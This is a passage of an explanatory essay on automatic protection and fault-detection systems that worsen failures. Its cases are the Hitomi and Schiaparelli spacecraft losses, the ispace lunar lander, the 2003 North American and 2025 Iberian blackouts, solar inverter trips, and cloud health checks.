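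A constant error of this kind is called the gyroscope's bias, and the software can calculate it using the star tracker. If the integrated angle gains 0.1 degrees on the tracker's angle every 10 seconds, the gyroscope must be reading 0.01 degrees a second too high. The software stores this figure as its bias estimate and subtracts it from every later gyroscope reading. While the tracker is blind, the attitude stays accurate only if the estimate is good, because subtracting the wrong bias has the same effect as a faulty gyroscope.

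Spacecraft usually do this with a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate part of the way toward each new measurement. In the simplest case, this fraction, called the gain, is K = P/(P + R), where P is the uncertainty the filter calculates for its own estimate and R is the uncertainty of the sensor, both expressed as squared errors. If P and R are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the measurement, and if P is nine times R, it moves 90% of the way. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, write that the agency has flown such filters on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and dozens of earlier ones without attributing any failure to them.

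### Hitomi's imaginary rotation

On 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch, Hitomi turned from the Crab Nebula toward a distant galaxy. The turn was due to end at about 3:22 a.m. Japanese time, when the satellite was out of contact with its main ground station. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view until 4:00. At about 4:10 the tracker identified stars and the filter restarted.

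The designers had set a high gain for these restarts so that observations could resume quickly. The high gain also made the bias estimate overshoot until further tracker readings brought it down. This had happened harmlessly after earlier turns. A review panel had discussed the overshoot before launch and decided to keep the settings, although not all its members agreed. This time the tracker lost its stars again almost immediately, probably because its default settings left it too few bright ones. The bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour, when the gyroscope's real bias was about 0.3.

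Hitomi was not turning, but after subtracting the false bias the software calculated a rotation of about 22 degrees an hour. To stop this rotation, it used the reaction wheels, heavy flywheels that turn a satellite one way by spinning faster the other way. This created a real rotation in the opposite direction. The calculated rate reached zero once the satellite was really turning at about 22 degrees an hour. The satellite kept turning at that rate, so the telescope's pointing drifted steadily for as long as the offset lasted.

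The star tracker recovered at about 4:14 and gave correct readings, but the filter rejected any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error reaches one degree after 2 minutes and 46 seconds, and about 1.4 degrees after four minutes. The tracker seems to have recovered about a minute too late, although JAXA could reconstruct these times only to the minute. Each rejection left the false bias in place, so the error kept growing. At the same rate, it would have reached about 128 degrees by shortly after 10:00. At the last radio contact, the Sun was about 123 degrees from the axis that should have pointed roughly toward it.

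The one-degree rule had a reasonable purpose, since star trackers occasionally produce stray readings and gyroscopes are accurate enough for a spacecraft to rely on them alone for a while. Hitomi carried a second tracker, but the engineers were using only one because they had not finished adjusting the pair in orbit.

### A check that compared the estimate with itself

A satellite that turns its solar panels away from the Sun will soon run out of power, so Hitomi's software monitored the Sun's direction and was supposed to enter a safe mode if the angle grew too large. Hitomi had a sun sensor, but it measured accurately only within 20 degrees of its axis, and normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off. The project team worried that using the sensor might trigger the safe mode during a legitimate observation and waste observing time. At the team's request, the software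 calculated the Sun's direction from the estimated attitude instead.

The check therefore could not detect a wrong estimate. While Hitomi turned away from the Sun, its estimated attitude stayed on target, so the calculated Sun angle stayed normal. The designers had considered two other alarms, one for a long run of missing tracker updates and one for the Sun leaving a 41-degree field of view, but adopted neither. They relied instead on ground staff to watch a counter of missed updates, but JAXA found that nobody had communicated the procedure properly.

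Ground controllers could have noticed the wrong attitude when Hitomi passed over stations in Spain and Australia at 5:49, 7:31 and 9:52. Its signals contained signs of the problem, including falling power and odd temperatures, but the team was using these contacts only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the data.

### The safe mode

Meanwhile, angular momentum was also building up in the wheels. Outside forces constantly twist a satellite. For example, the Earth pulls slightly harder on the nearer end of a long one. The wheels absorb the twist by storing angular momentum, and electromagnets remove that momentum by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. The software needs the correct attitude to command the right push. Its estimate was wrong, so the magnets failed to unload the wheels, and at the last contact the stored momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds,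 close to the limit of 120.

JAXA estimates that the wheels passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10. In a second misdiagnosis, the software attributed this to a failure of wheel control, although the wheels had carried out every command, and switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. That mode should have saved the satellite. It abandoned the false estimate, switched to backup equipment and searched for the Sun with the sun sensor. It was then supposed to hold the panels toward the Sun in a slow spin until engineers could intervene.

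But the thruster settings had been wrong since 28 February. Hitomi's mass distribution changed when it extended a long boom carrying some of its instruments, so a support company calculated new settings. One of the company's tools produced negative numbers that an operator had to enter into another tool as positive ones. The operator was doing this task for the first time, had no manual, and left the minus signs in. A colleague asked for a simulator run without explaining that it was needed to check the new settings, and the check never took place. JAXA sent the settings to the satellite without confirming that anyone had verified them.

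JAXA explains the effect with a simplified case. Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction around one axis, and thrusters 2 and 4 turn it in the negative direction. Suppose the satellite is turning in the positive direction and the controller commands a negative push of 100 units.

| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct firing times (s) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
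| Firing times with the wrong signs (s) | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After the fuel-saving step (s) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The fuel-saving step subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them, because firing all four thrusters together wastes fuel without turning the satellite. With the wrong signs, the smallest time was −100, and subtracting it turned a command to brake into a command to accelerate. Commands for a positive push still worked. So whichever way the satellite was turning at first, it would end up accelerating in the positive direction. The same was true of the other two axes.

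The faster Hitomi spun, the more the thrusters fired to brake it, which made it spin faster still. For about six hours before that, the wheels had turned it at 0.006 degrees a second. Its boom could withstand 90 to 125 degrees a second, depending on the axis, and its solar panels about 150. Hitomi broke apart at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after the thrusters took over. The stuck bias and the stored momentum appear in the satellite's data, but investigators reconstructed the thruster stage from simulations and the tracked debris because Hitomi was out of contact by then.

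When the thruster mode took over, the satellite's wheels were overloaded, its power was low and nobody was monitoring it. The thrusters could apply far more torque than the wheels, and their settings had gone untested for four weeks because a healthy satellite doesn't use them. Hitomi also had a gentler safe mode that used the wheels, and entering it would have reset the bias estimate. According to JAXA's analysis, if a wide-angle sun sensor had triggered this mode at 30 degrees, the satellite would have recovered without the thrusters. Instead, reaching the momentum limit led almost directly to thruster control. Hitomi's successor has a sun sensor with a wider view, three star trackers and a reworked fault detection system, according to *Status of x-ray imaging and spectroscopy mission (XRISM)*.

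### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander for Mars. It had no star tracker. Its software used a sun sensor to set its attitude estimate before the lander entered the atmosphere on 19 October 2016, and from then on relied on integrating gyroscope readings.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung so violently that one gyroscope reached the top of its range. According to *ExoMars 2016*, the report of ESA's inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the software integrated the maximum rate for as long as the gyroscope signalled that it was saturated. This treated the lander as spinning steadily in one direction, when it was actually swinging to and fro. The signal lasted about one second (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, 2016) and left the estimated attitude wrong by about 165 degrees, nearly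 upside down. The engineers had expected it to last 15 milliseconds. At the same rate, that would have caused an error of only about 2.5 degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded.

The error did no harm until the radar switched on almost a minute later. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get the altitude. The cosine is close to 1 for a lander hanging almost straight down, but it is −0.97 for a tilt of 165 degrees, so a correct distance of 4 km became an altitude of −3.9 km.

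The software compared the radar with the motion sensors and correctly found that they disagreed. The designers had assumed that the radar would be at fault in any disagreement, but they knew the lander couldn't land without it. So after more than five seconds of failed checks, the software accepted the radar anyway. It combined the radar's correct distances with the false attitude and calculated an altitude below ground, which met the condition for dropping the parachute. The thrusters were supposed to stop once the lander's combined energy of height and speed was low enough, and the large negative height met that condition too. They fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander fell 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

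One false rate corrupted the estimates of attitude, then altitude, and then every decision that depended on altitude. The failure didn't escalate as Hitomi's spin did, since the software dropped the parachute once and stopped the thrusters once. Tolker-Nielsen lists simple tests that would have exposed the error: altitude can't be negative, and it can't fall from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The radar echoes also showed that the lander was not upside down. The inquiry board thought that a landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board. It attributed the weak fault handling partly to a shortage of funds, which had led the project to replace duplicated electronics with a single set, and to pressure to meet the launch window, which encouraged shortcuts.

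### ispace's rejected altitude

The ispace lander descended toward the Moon's Atlas crater on 26 April 2023. As it crossed the rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace (2023), the software attributed the difference between this measurement and its own estimate to a faulty sensor, and ignored the altitude readings from then on. The company had designed the software to filter out such readings so that the lander would stay stable if the sensor failed.

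When its estimated altitude reached zero, the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. The rest of the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes at that speed, and the lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. The rim accounts for about 3 km of the altitude error. ispace does not explain the other 2 km, but an altitude estimate can also accumulate errors when it receives no altitude readings.

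The company had changed the landing site after its main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta, in the lunar exploration newsletter *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's briefing that it had tested extensively for the original site, which lies on a plain. A limit on believable altitude changes that works over a plain can be wrong at the edge of a crater.

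### Which value to discard

A plausibility check can show that two values disagree, but not which one is wrong. Designers have to decide in advance which value the software should reject, or give it more evidence for choosing between them.

| Spacecraft | Correct reading | Wrong estimate | Response of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | Star tracker's attitude | Attitude from the gyroscopes | Rejected the reading |
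| Schiaparelli | Radar's distance | Attitude from the gyroscopes | Accepted the reading and kept the wrong attitude |
| ispace, 2023 | Rangefinder's altitude | Lander's own altitude | Rejected the reading |

Software should not always trust the sensor, even though the reading was right in all three cases. A check that correctly discards a bad reading doesn't cause a crash, so it doesn't appear in accident investigations. Sensors also fail in space. When ispace lost a second lander in June 2025, the rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that valid readings had arrived too late for the lander to slow down, and ruled out the guidance software as the cause.

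Changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a two-degree limit, Hitomi's filter would probably have accepted readings from the returning star tracker, but it would also have accepted stray readings that the one-degree limit rejected. Removing the check is not a good option either. Carpenter and D'Souza call rejection essential in the type of Kalman filter that spacecraft use, because the filter treats curved relationships as straight lines and breaks down if a correction is too large.

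Their recommended test makes the limit depend on the filter's uncertainty. For a single measurement, it squares the difference between the reading and the prediction, then divides by the variance the filter expects for that difference (P + R). If the cutoff is a score of 9, the filter rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than three times the expected amount. Suppose a lander's filter estimates its altitude error at 100 metres and the rangefinder's at 10. A reading 3,000 metres from the prediction scores 891, so the filter rejects it. If the filter instead allows for an altitude error of 2,000 metres because the lander is crossing rough terrain, the same reading scores 2.25 and passes. An overconfident filter therefore rejects the good measurements it needs to correct its estimate.

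Engineers can recover from this if they notice in time. When the estimate still seems sound, Carpenter and D'Souza suggest keeping it and resetting the filter's uncertainty. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) also warns that some bias models go stale when updates stop, and recommends a kind in which an old estimate gradually fades. How much this would have helped Hitomi depends on how quickly its false bias would have faded.

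The length of a disagreement is a further clue to its cause, because a stray reading lasts only a moment. Hitomi's star tracker disagreed with the filter for almost six hours, and JAXA concluded that software should not keep rejecting a star tracker for long periods. But a long disagreement rules out only stray readings, since a biased sensor would disagree for just as long. Carpenter and D'Souza also recommend a command that forces the filter to accept a measurement that has failed the test. On Hitomi, this could have corrected the attitude estimate. Schiaparelli's software forced in the radar's measurements automatically. The measured distances were correct, but the attitude estimate was wrong, so using them led the software to drop the parachute.

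## Protective devices that disconnect and spread the fault: power grids

Hitomi, Schiaparelli and the ispace lander each had one controller in charge of one machine. A power grid has thousands of automatic devices, most of which look after a single line, transformer or power station. A protective device measures conditions at its own piece of equipment and disconnects, or "trips", it when a measurement crosses a limit. This usually saves the equipment and usually helps the grid too, because a short circuit disturbs everything connected to it. But customers go on using the electricity that the tripped line or power station was delivering, so the rest of the grid has to deliver it. If the neighbouring equipment is already close to its limits, it trips as well. Protective devices can black out a whole region this way even when each one works as intended.

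### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

The current in a power grid repeatedly reverses direction, and the number of full cycles per second is its frequency, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less, so it shows whether generation matches demand. If it falls too far, automatic equipment restores the balance by cutting off some customers, a step called load shedding.

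Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through the grid. It varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power. Active power flows from generators to customers and runs their appliances. Reactive power flows back and forth as the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines build up and collapse in every cycle. It does no useful work, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and supplies it when lightly loaded, so a line carrying unusually little power can raise the voltage. Engineers measure active power in megawatts (MW) and the combination of active and reactive power in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

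### How a distance relay recognizes a short circuit

When a live wire touches a tree, a large current flows to the ground and the voltage nearby drops. The most common protective device on transmission lines, the distance relay, detects this combination. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the relay divides the voltage by the current to get the line's apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A wire's impedance grows with its length, so the result also indicates the distance to the short circuit. On a line with 0.4 ohms per kilometre, a short circuit 50 km away gives 20 ohms, and one 160 km away gives 64 ohms.

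The relay also calculates an impedance on a healthy line, because customers draw current. For a line at V kilovolts (kV) carrying S megavolt-amperes (MVA), the result is Z = V²/S ohms. At 345 kV and 1,000 MVA, that is 345² ÷ 1,000, or about 119 ohms. If the voltage sags to 90% of that level and the load grows to 1,500 MVA, the result falls to about 64 ohms, the same as for the short circuit 160 km away.

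This calculation ignores the phase angle, which is how far the current wave lags behind the voltage wave. Real relays take it into account, which normally helps them distinguish a short circuit from ordinary load, because the current lags much further in a short circuit. It helps less when the line is also carrying a lot of reactive power, which makes the load's current lag further too.

Each relay has three elements, called zones, with different reaches. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips it without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the end of the line and waits one or two seconds, as a backup for equipment closer to the fault. To detect distant faults, zone 3 has to treat fairly high impedances as short circuits, so it is the zone most likely to misidentify a heavy load as a fault.

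### Sammis-Star

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northeastern Ohio began to fail at 3:05 p.m. Several touched trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed, so the relays on those lines were responding to real short circuits. Each time a line failed, its current shifted to the remaining lines. At 4:05:57 p.m. a zone 3 relay disconnected the 345 kV line between Sammis and Star, which cut the last path at that voltage from southeastern Ohio to northern Ohio.

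The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit. It was carrying more than its emergency rating at a depressed voltage, and its reactive power flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. The relay measured voltage and current correctly, but under these conditions its rule could not distinguish an overload from a distant fault. Like the pilots in the flight simulator who thought they had not yet stopped, it drew the wrong inference from accurate readings. The task force concluded that the relay had operated as designed.

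The trip also made the same mistake more likely elsewhere. Suppose four identical 345 kV lines share 3,000 MVA equally. Each carries 750 MVA, and its relay calculates an impedance of 159 ohms. After one line trips, the other three carry 1,000 MVA each and their relays calculate 119 ohms. If a second line trips and the voltage drops to 90%, the last two relays calculate 64 ohms. With zone 3 set to trip below 70 ohms, both remaining lines disconnect a second or two later, though neither has a fault. This is runaway, as in the simple loop, because each disconnection enlarges the deviation that causes the next one.

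Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays or their equivalents disconnected another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Some of the relays were zone 2 relays in Michigan that their owners had set to reach far beyond the lines they protected and to trip without the usual delay. With the direct routes gone, power surged around Lake Erie toward Detroit and Cleveland, and relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as if it were a short circuit. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down, in an area with about 50 million people.

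The task force estimated that, without the zone 2 and zone 3 trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 or 30 minutes while its wires heated up and sagged. One smaller line had survived for 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its rated load. The grid remained stable until 4:10:38, so operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to recognize the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio. It is doubtful that they would have used this time well, since computer failures at FirstEnergy had lasted from 2:14 until almost 4:00. The task force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it and sped it up.

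Tripping also helped to end the cascade. Once the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, the areas to the south and west remained mostly unaffected. Most of New England also separated and kept its power, since it had enough generation to meet its own demand after some load shedding. If the relays had not disconnected anything, more equipment would probably have been damaged, and the disturbance might have spread further. Many regions had already removed zone 3 relays from their highest-voltage lines before 2003, giving up some backup protection in return for fewer false trips.

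### The Blue Cut fire

Thirteen years later in California, protective software acted on an incorrect frequency reading. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a group of major transmission lines in the Cajon Pass and caused 15 short circuits by the end of the day. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, concentrates on a short circuit at 11:45 a.m. Relays correctly disconnected the faulty line in about 42 milliseconds. Nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation also stopped, even though the fault had not cut off any solar plants.

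Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step, the inverter continually estimates the grid's frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. A short circuit can distort this wave and make it jump forward or backward.

A jump in the wave can make an inverter calculate a false frequency. A simplified inverter might time a single cycle, which takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz. If the wave jumps back by 20 degrees, or one-eighteenth of a cycle, that cycle appears to take 17.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to 56.8 Hz. The inverters in California used a more complex calculation but made the same kind of error. Their manufacturer had set them to trip within 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, at any frequency of 57 Hz or below. About 700 MW tripped for this reason, although the true frequency of the western grid never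 fell below 59.867 Hz.

The setting came from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard that had taken effect that June. The standard's table for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz, and manufacturers and solar developers took this as an instruction to disconnect. NERC recommended reviewing the standard to make clear that a generator may trip at such frequencies if it needs to protect itself, but does not have to.

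Another 450 MW or so stopped because of a correct measurement. The voltage really had dropped below 90% of normal, and many inverters pause at that level by design. They took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on protection against excessive current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found. (The figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the total.)

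This did not cause a cascade. The frequency dipped a little and recovered in about seven minutes. NERC was concerned because the event was not isolated. The local utility and California's grid operator found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. In NERC's simulations of a future with much more solar power, a single transmission fault could push the voltage below the 90% threshold at inverters with a combined output of about 7,200 MW.

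The manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. Five seconds is more than a hundred times as long as the fault lasted, so a momentary distortion can no longer cause a false frequency trip. After another California fire in October 2017, NERC found no false frequency trips. Most of the inverters that tripped did so because of voltage spikes shorter than a single cycle, which the delay did not address. Similar losses continued, and more than 100 large solar plants in California cut their output by gigawatts during faults in 2021, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022).

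### Many devices acting alike

The faulty vane on Lion Air 610 endangered one aircraft. Unrelated errors in thousands of inverters would endanger almost nothing, since only a few would trip wrongly at any moment and the grid keeps enough generation in reserve to replace them. At Blue Cut, however, the errors had a common cause. NERC traced the false frequency to one inverter model, whose units all used the same calculation and setting and received roughly the same distorted wave. The task force reached a similar conclusion about the 2003 blackout, calling the zone 2 and zone 3 relays the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the blackout's spread.

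Each relay or inverter disconnected its equipment and then did nothing more, but its action changed the measurements of the others, so the escalation happened across the group. Similar cascades occur in software when many servers share the same health check.

A cascade continues if each trip changes the next device's measurement enough to reach that device's limit. Suppose every power station in a region absorbs reactive power, so losing any one of them raises the voltage by 1 kV. If the stations trip at 435, 437 and 439 kV, a voltage of 435 kV trips the first, the voltage rises to 436 kV and the cascade stops. If they trip at 435, 436 and 437 kV, the first trip causes the second, which causes the third. If they all trip at 435 kV, they disconnect at the same time. Real voltages differ from place to place and power stations vary in size, but a cascade of roughly this kind blacked out Spain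 and Portugal in 2025.

### Iberia before the cascade

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. It was the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first driven by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The 49-member panel included people from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and from the Spanish regulator, but experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

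The voltage in Spain began to vary significantly at about 10:30 that morning. Later, the power flows began to oscillate. Oscillations can grow until they pull a grid apart, so the Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol for damping them. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the transmission lines, which raised the voltage. ENTSO-E notes that the voltage was still within the operating range at this stage. As at Moerdijk, a correct diagnosis led to a remedy with a harmful side effect, although here the remedy also fixed the original problem.

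Grid operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Red Eléctrica's staff switched these by hand. During the oscillations the voltage had at times been too low, so the staff had to disconnect some of the reactors, and they did not reconnect them all. Connecting reactors helped hold the voltage steady until 12:32. At that point, about 58% of the total reactor capacity was connected, and the staff could not connect the rest in time.

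Power stations can absorb reactive power too, but in Spain most of this absorption did not respond to the voltage as it needed to. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active power. A plant that absorbs one unit of reactive power for every five of active power absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW, whatever the voltage. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, and the voltage rises. Some plants could also change their output almost instantly, which would change the voltage abruptly too.

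Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust how much reactive power they absorbed as the voltage changed. The rules required them to match a reference value at least 75% of the time but did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and stations that missed the target faced no penalty. ENTSO-E found that some generators failed to meet even this requirement, though it acknowledged that some may have had exemptions.

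Spain's 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators were permitted to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so some power stations could start to trip at the top of the normal voltage range.

### Twenty-four seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation trips in Granada |
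| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The Granada loss began when a transformer connecting generators to the grid tripped. The grid could easily replace the 355 MW of active power it lost, but those generators had also been absorbing reactive power. Without that absorption, the voltage rose and more generators reached their limits and disconnected, each removing more absorption. In the three groups of trips listed above, Spain lost about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds.

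Smaller devices also helped raise the voltage. An inverter company told ENTSO-E that some rooftop solar systems had tripped too, and the higher voltage made customers' equipment draw more power. Both effects made the local networks take more electricity from the transmission grid. This changed the flows so that some transmission lines carried less than before, and the voltage on them rose further. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, calls the result a "voltage runaway", and it was also a runaway in the sense of the simple loop.

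With so much generation gone, the frequency dropped toward 48 Hz and automatic load shedding began to disconnect customers, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Load shedding is the right remedy when demand exceeds supply, and by then it did, but the shortage existed because rising voltage kept disconnecting the generators. ENTSO-E concluded that load shedding could not stop the blackout because of its "overvoltage nature". Disconnecting customers can in principle even raise the voltage, because it lightens the load on the lines. The panel recommended modernizing these emergency plans to account for fast voltage changes.

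### Correct readings and unsuitable settings

Most of the protective devices in Spain were probably reacting to real conditions. The voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). This does not count as a voltage violation under Europe's system for classifying grid incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds, longer than the whole cascade lasted.

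An overvoltage trip suits a local problem. If the voltage is too high at one power station, disconnecting that station protects its equipment and barely affects the rest of the grid. If the voltage is too high across a region and the stations are helping to hold it down, disconnecting them removes some of that help. A device that measures only its own voltage cannot distinguish these situations, just as the relay at Sammis-Star could not distinguish a heavy load from a distant short circuit. The load-shedding equipment likewise measured a real fall in frequency and applied the remedy for a shortage.

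ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings either diverged from the applicable requirements or were "not aligned with system needs". Only in the first case has the owner broken a rule, which matters for assigning responsibility, but the effect on the grid is the same in both. When the panel published its factual account in October 2025, it still did not know the reasons for two of the Badajoz trips, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. At the start of the Badajoz losses, the 400 kV grid measured 435.4 kV, barely above its permitted maximum, and the generation loss itself may already have affected that reading.

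EPRI reports that Spain's grid repeatedly breached its voltage limits before the blackout and that overvoltage frequently disconnected generators and customers. It interprets these events as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control. Each earlier disconnection could have been mistaken for a success, because the protective equipment disconnected its own station and the grid survived.

### No single cause, and a dispute over responsibility

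The panel found no single root cause and attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid changes in output and generator disconnections. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as saying that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That is fair as a statement about the technology, since wind and solar plants can control voltage if their equipment and the rules allow it. But most of the plants running in Spain that day did not control voltage, so a grid that depended on them needed other sources of voltage control.

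The panel expressly declined to assign liability, which is still disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025) stated soon after the blackout that its reactors had operated correctly, but that such fixed equipment could not make up for generators that failed to provide the dynamic voltage control the rules required. Its *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) claimed that no action or breach by the operator had led to the blackout. The large electricity companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, the president of their association, argued that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (the large spinning machines of conventional power stations) and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage control.

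ENTSO-E's findings support part of each case. Some generators did diverge from the voltage rules, as Red Eléctrica says. But the panel also lists Red Eléctrica's damping measures and its slow, manual switching of the reactors among the causes, so it is hard to argue that the operator's actions contributed nothing. The findings do not show that Red Eléctrica broke a rule, because the damping followed an agreed protocol.

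The Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), held that the grid already had the rules and mechanisms needed to guarantee supply. In April 2026 it opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the owners of many power stations, including Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol. It stressed that the blackout had many causes and that the proceedings did not in themselves attribute it to any of the companies, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. Repsol sued Endesa, Iberdrola and Naturgy for €120 million in November and also holds Red Eléctrica responsible, according to *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (Irigoyen, 2026).

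The regulator had calculated its first proposed fines by early December 2026. They are for minor infringements, for which the maximum is €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). The regulator classed allegations as very serious in only three cases, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

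## Automatic recovery that removes healthy capacity: cloud computing

Cloud companies use software to monitor large pools of servers, much as relays monitor transmission lines. When a server seems to have failed, the software shifts its work to the others. As on a power grid, this helps if the diagnosis is right but can overload the remaining equipment if it is wrong. Diagnosis is also harder than on a grid, because often the only symptom is that an answer hasn't arrived.

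### Slow or dead

When a program sends a request to another computer and gets no answer, the other computer may have crashed, it may be busy, or the network may have delayed a message. The program sees the same silence in each case. Cristian and Fetzer (1999) point out that if nothing limits how long messages and computations can take, a process cannot distinguish a crashed partner from a very slow one. A guaranteed maximum delay would solve the problem, but cloud systems rarely offer one. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* therefore models failure detection as a mechanism that can make mistakes. Each process keeps a list of the others it currently suspects of having crashed.

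Automation usually first flags a server as possibly failed when a request exceeds its timeout, the longest time a program will wait for an answer. A long timeout ties up memory and connections, but with a short one, the automation treats healthy servers as failed. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout so that 99.9% of past requests would have finished within it. If most requests normally take about the same time, a small slowdown can push nearly all of them past this limit. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked well except just after software updates. A newly started server first had to open a secure connection to the service it called, which took longer than the timeout, so some of the server's first requests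 timed out.

### Health checks and failover

A load balancer distributes incoming requests among servers and uses health checks, which are automatic tests of whether each server should keep receiving requests. *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups* gives the default settings for one load balancer from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The balancer tests each server about every 30 seconds and normally waits up to 10 seconds for a reply. It removes a server after two consecutive failed checks and restores it after five consecutive successful ones.

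These settings make it easier to remove a server than to restore it. Suppose network trouble makes a healthy server fail one check in five at random. On average, the balancer removes the server after 30 checks and restores it after about 10 more, so the server is out of service a quarter of the time. If half the checks fail, the balancer removes the server after six checks on average and restores it after 62 more, so the server is out of service 91% of the time. The real balancer combines the results of several checkers, which should filter out isolated errors but not a fault that affects all the checkers.

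AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. If no server in a zone passes its checks, AWS removes the zone's address from the domain name system (DNS), the directory that programs use to find computers on a network. Traffic then fails over to the other zones. If every server in every zone fails its checks at once, the load balancer "fails open": it ignores the checks and sends traffic to all the servers. This rule doesn't help if nine in ten servers fail their checks, because the remaining tenth then receives all the traffic.

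AWS's *Failure Management*, a guide for customers, warns of a "downward spiral" in which removing overloaded servers overloads the rest. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 800. If the system removes three because of false alarms, the other seven receive about 114 each. They slow down and fail their health checks because they really are overloaded. As with the overloaded lines in Ohio, the later removals are based on accurate measurements but make the overload worse.

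Customers can lengthen the load balancer's timeouts and the intervals between checks, which keeps slow servers in use. Shorter settings remove broken servers sooner but also remove more busy ones. AWS recommends "deep" checks, which also test whether a server can reach the databases and other services it depends on. It warns customers to include only essential services, because otherwise a fault in a minor shared service could make every server fail its check.

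### Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025

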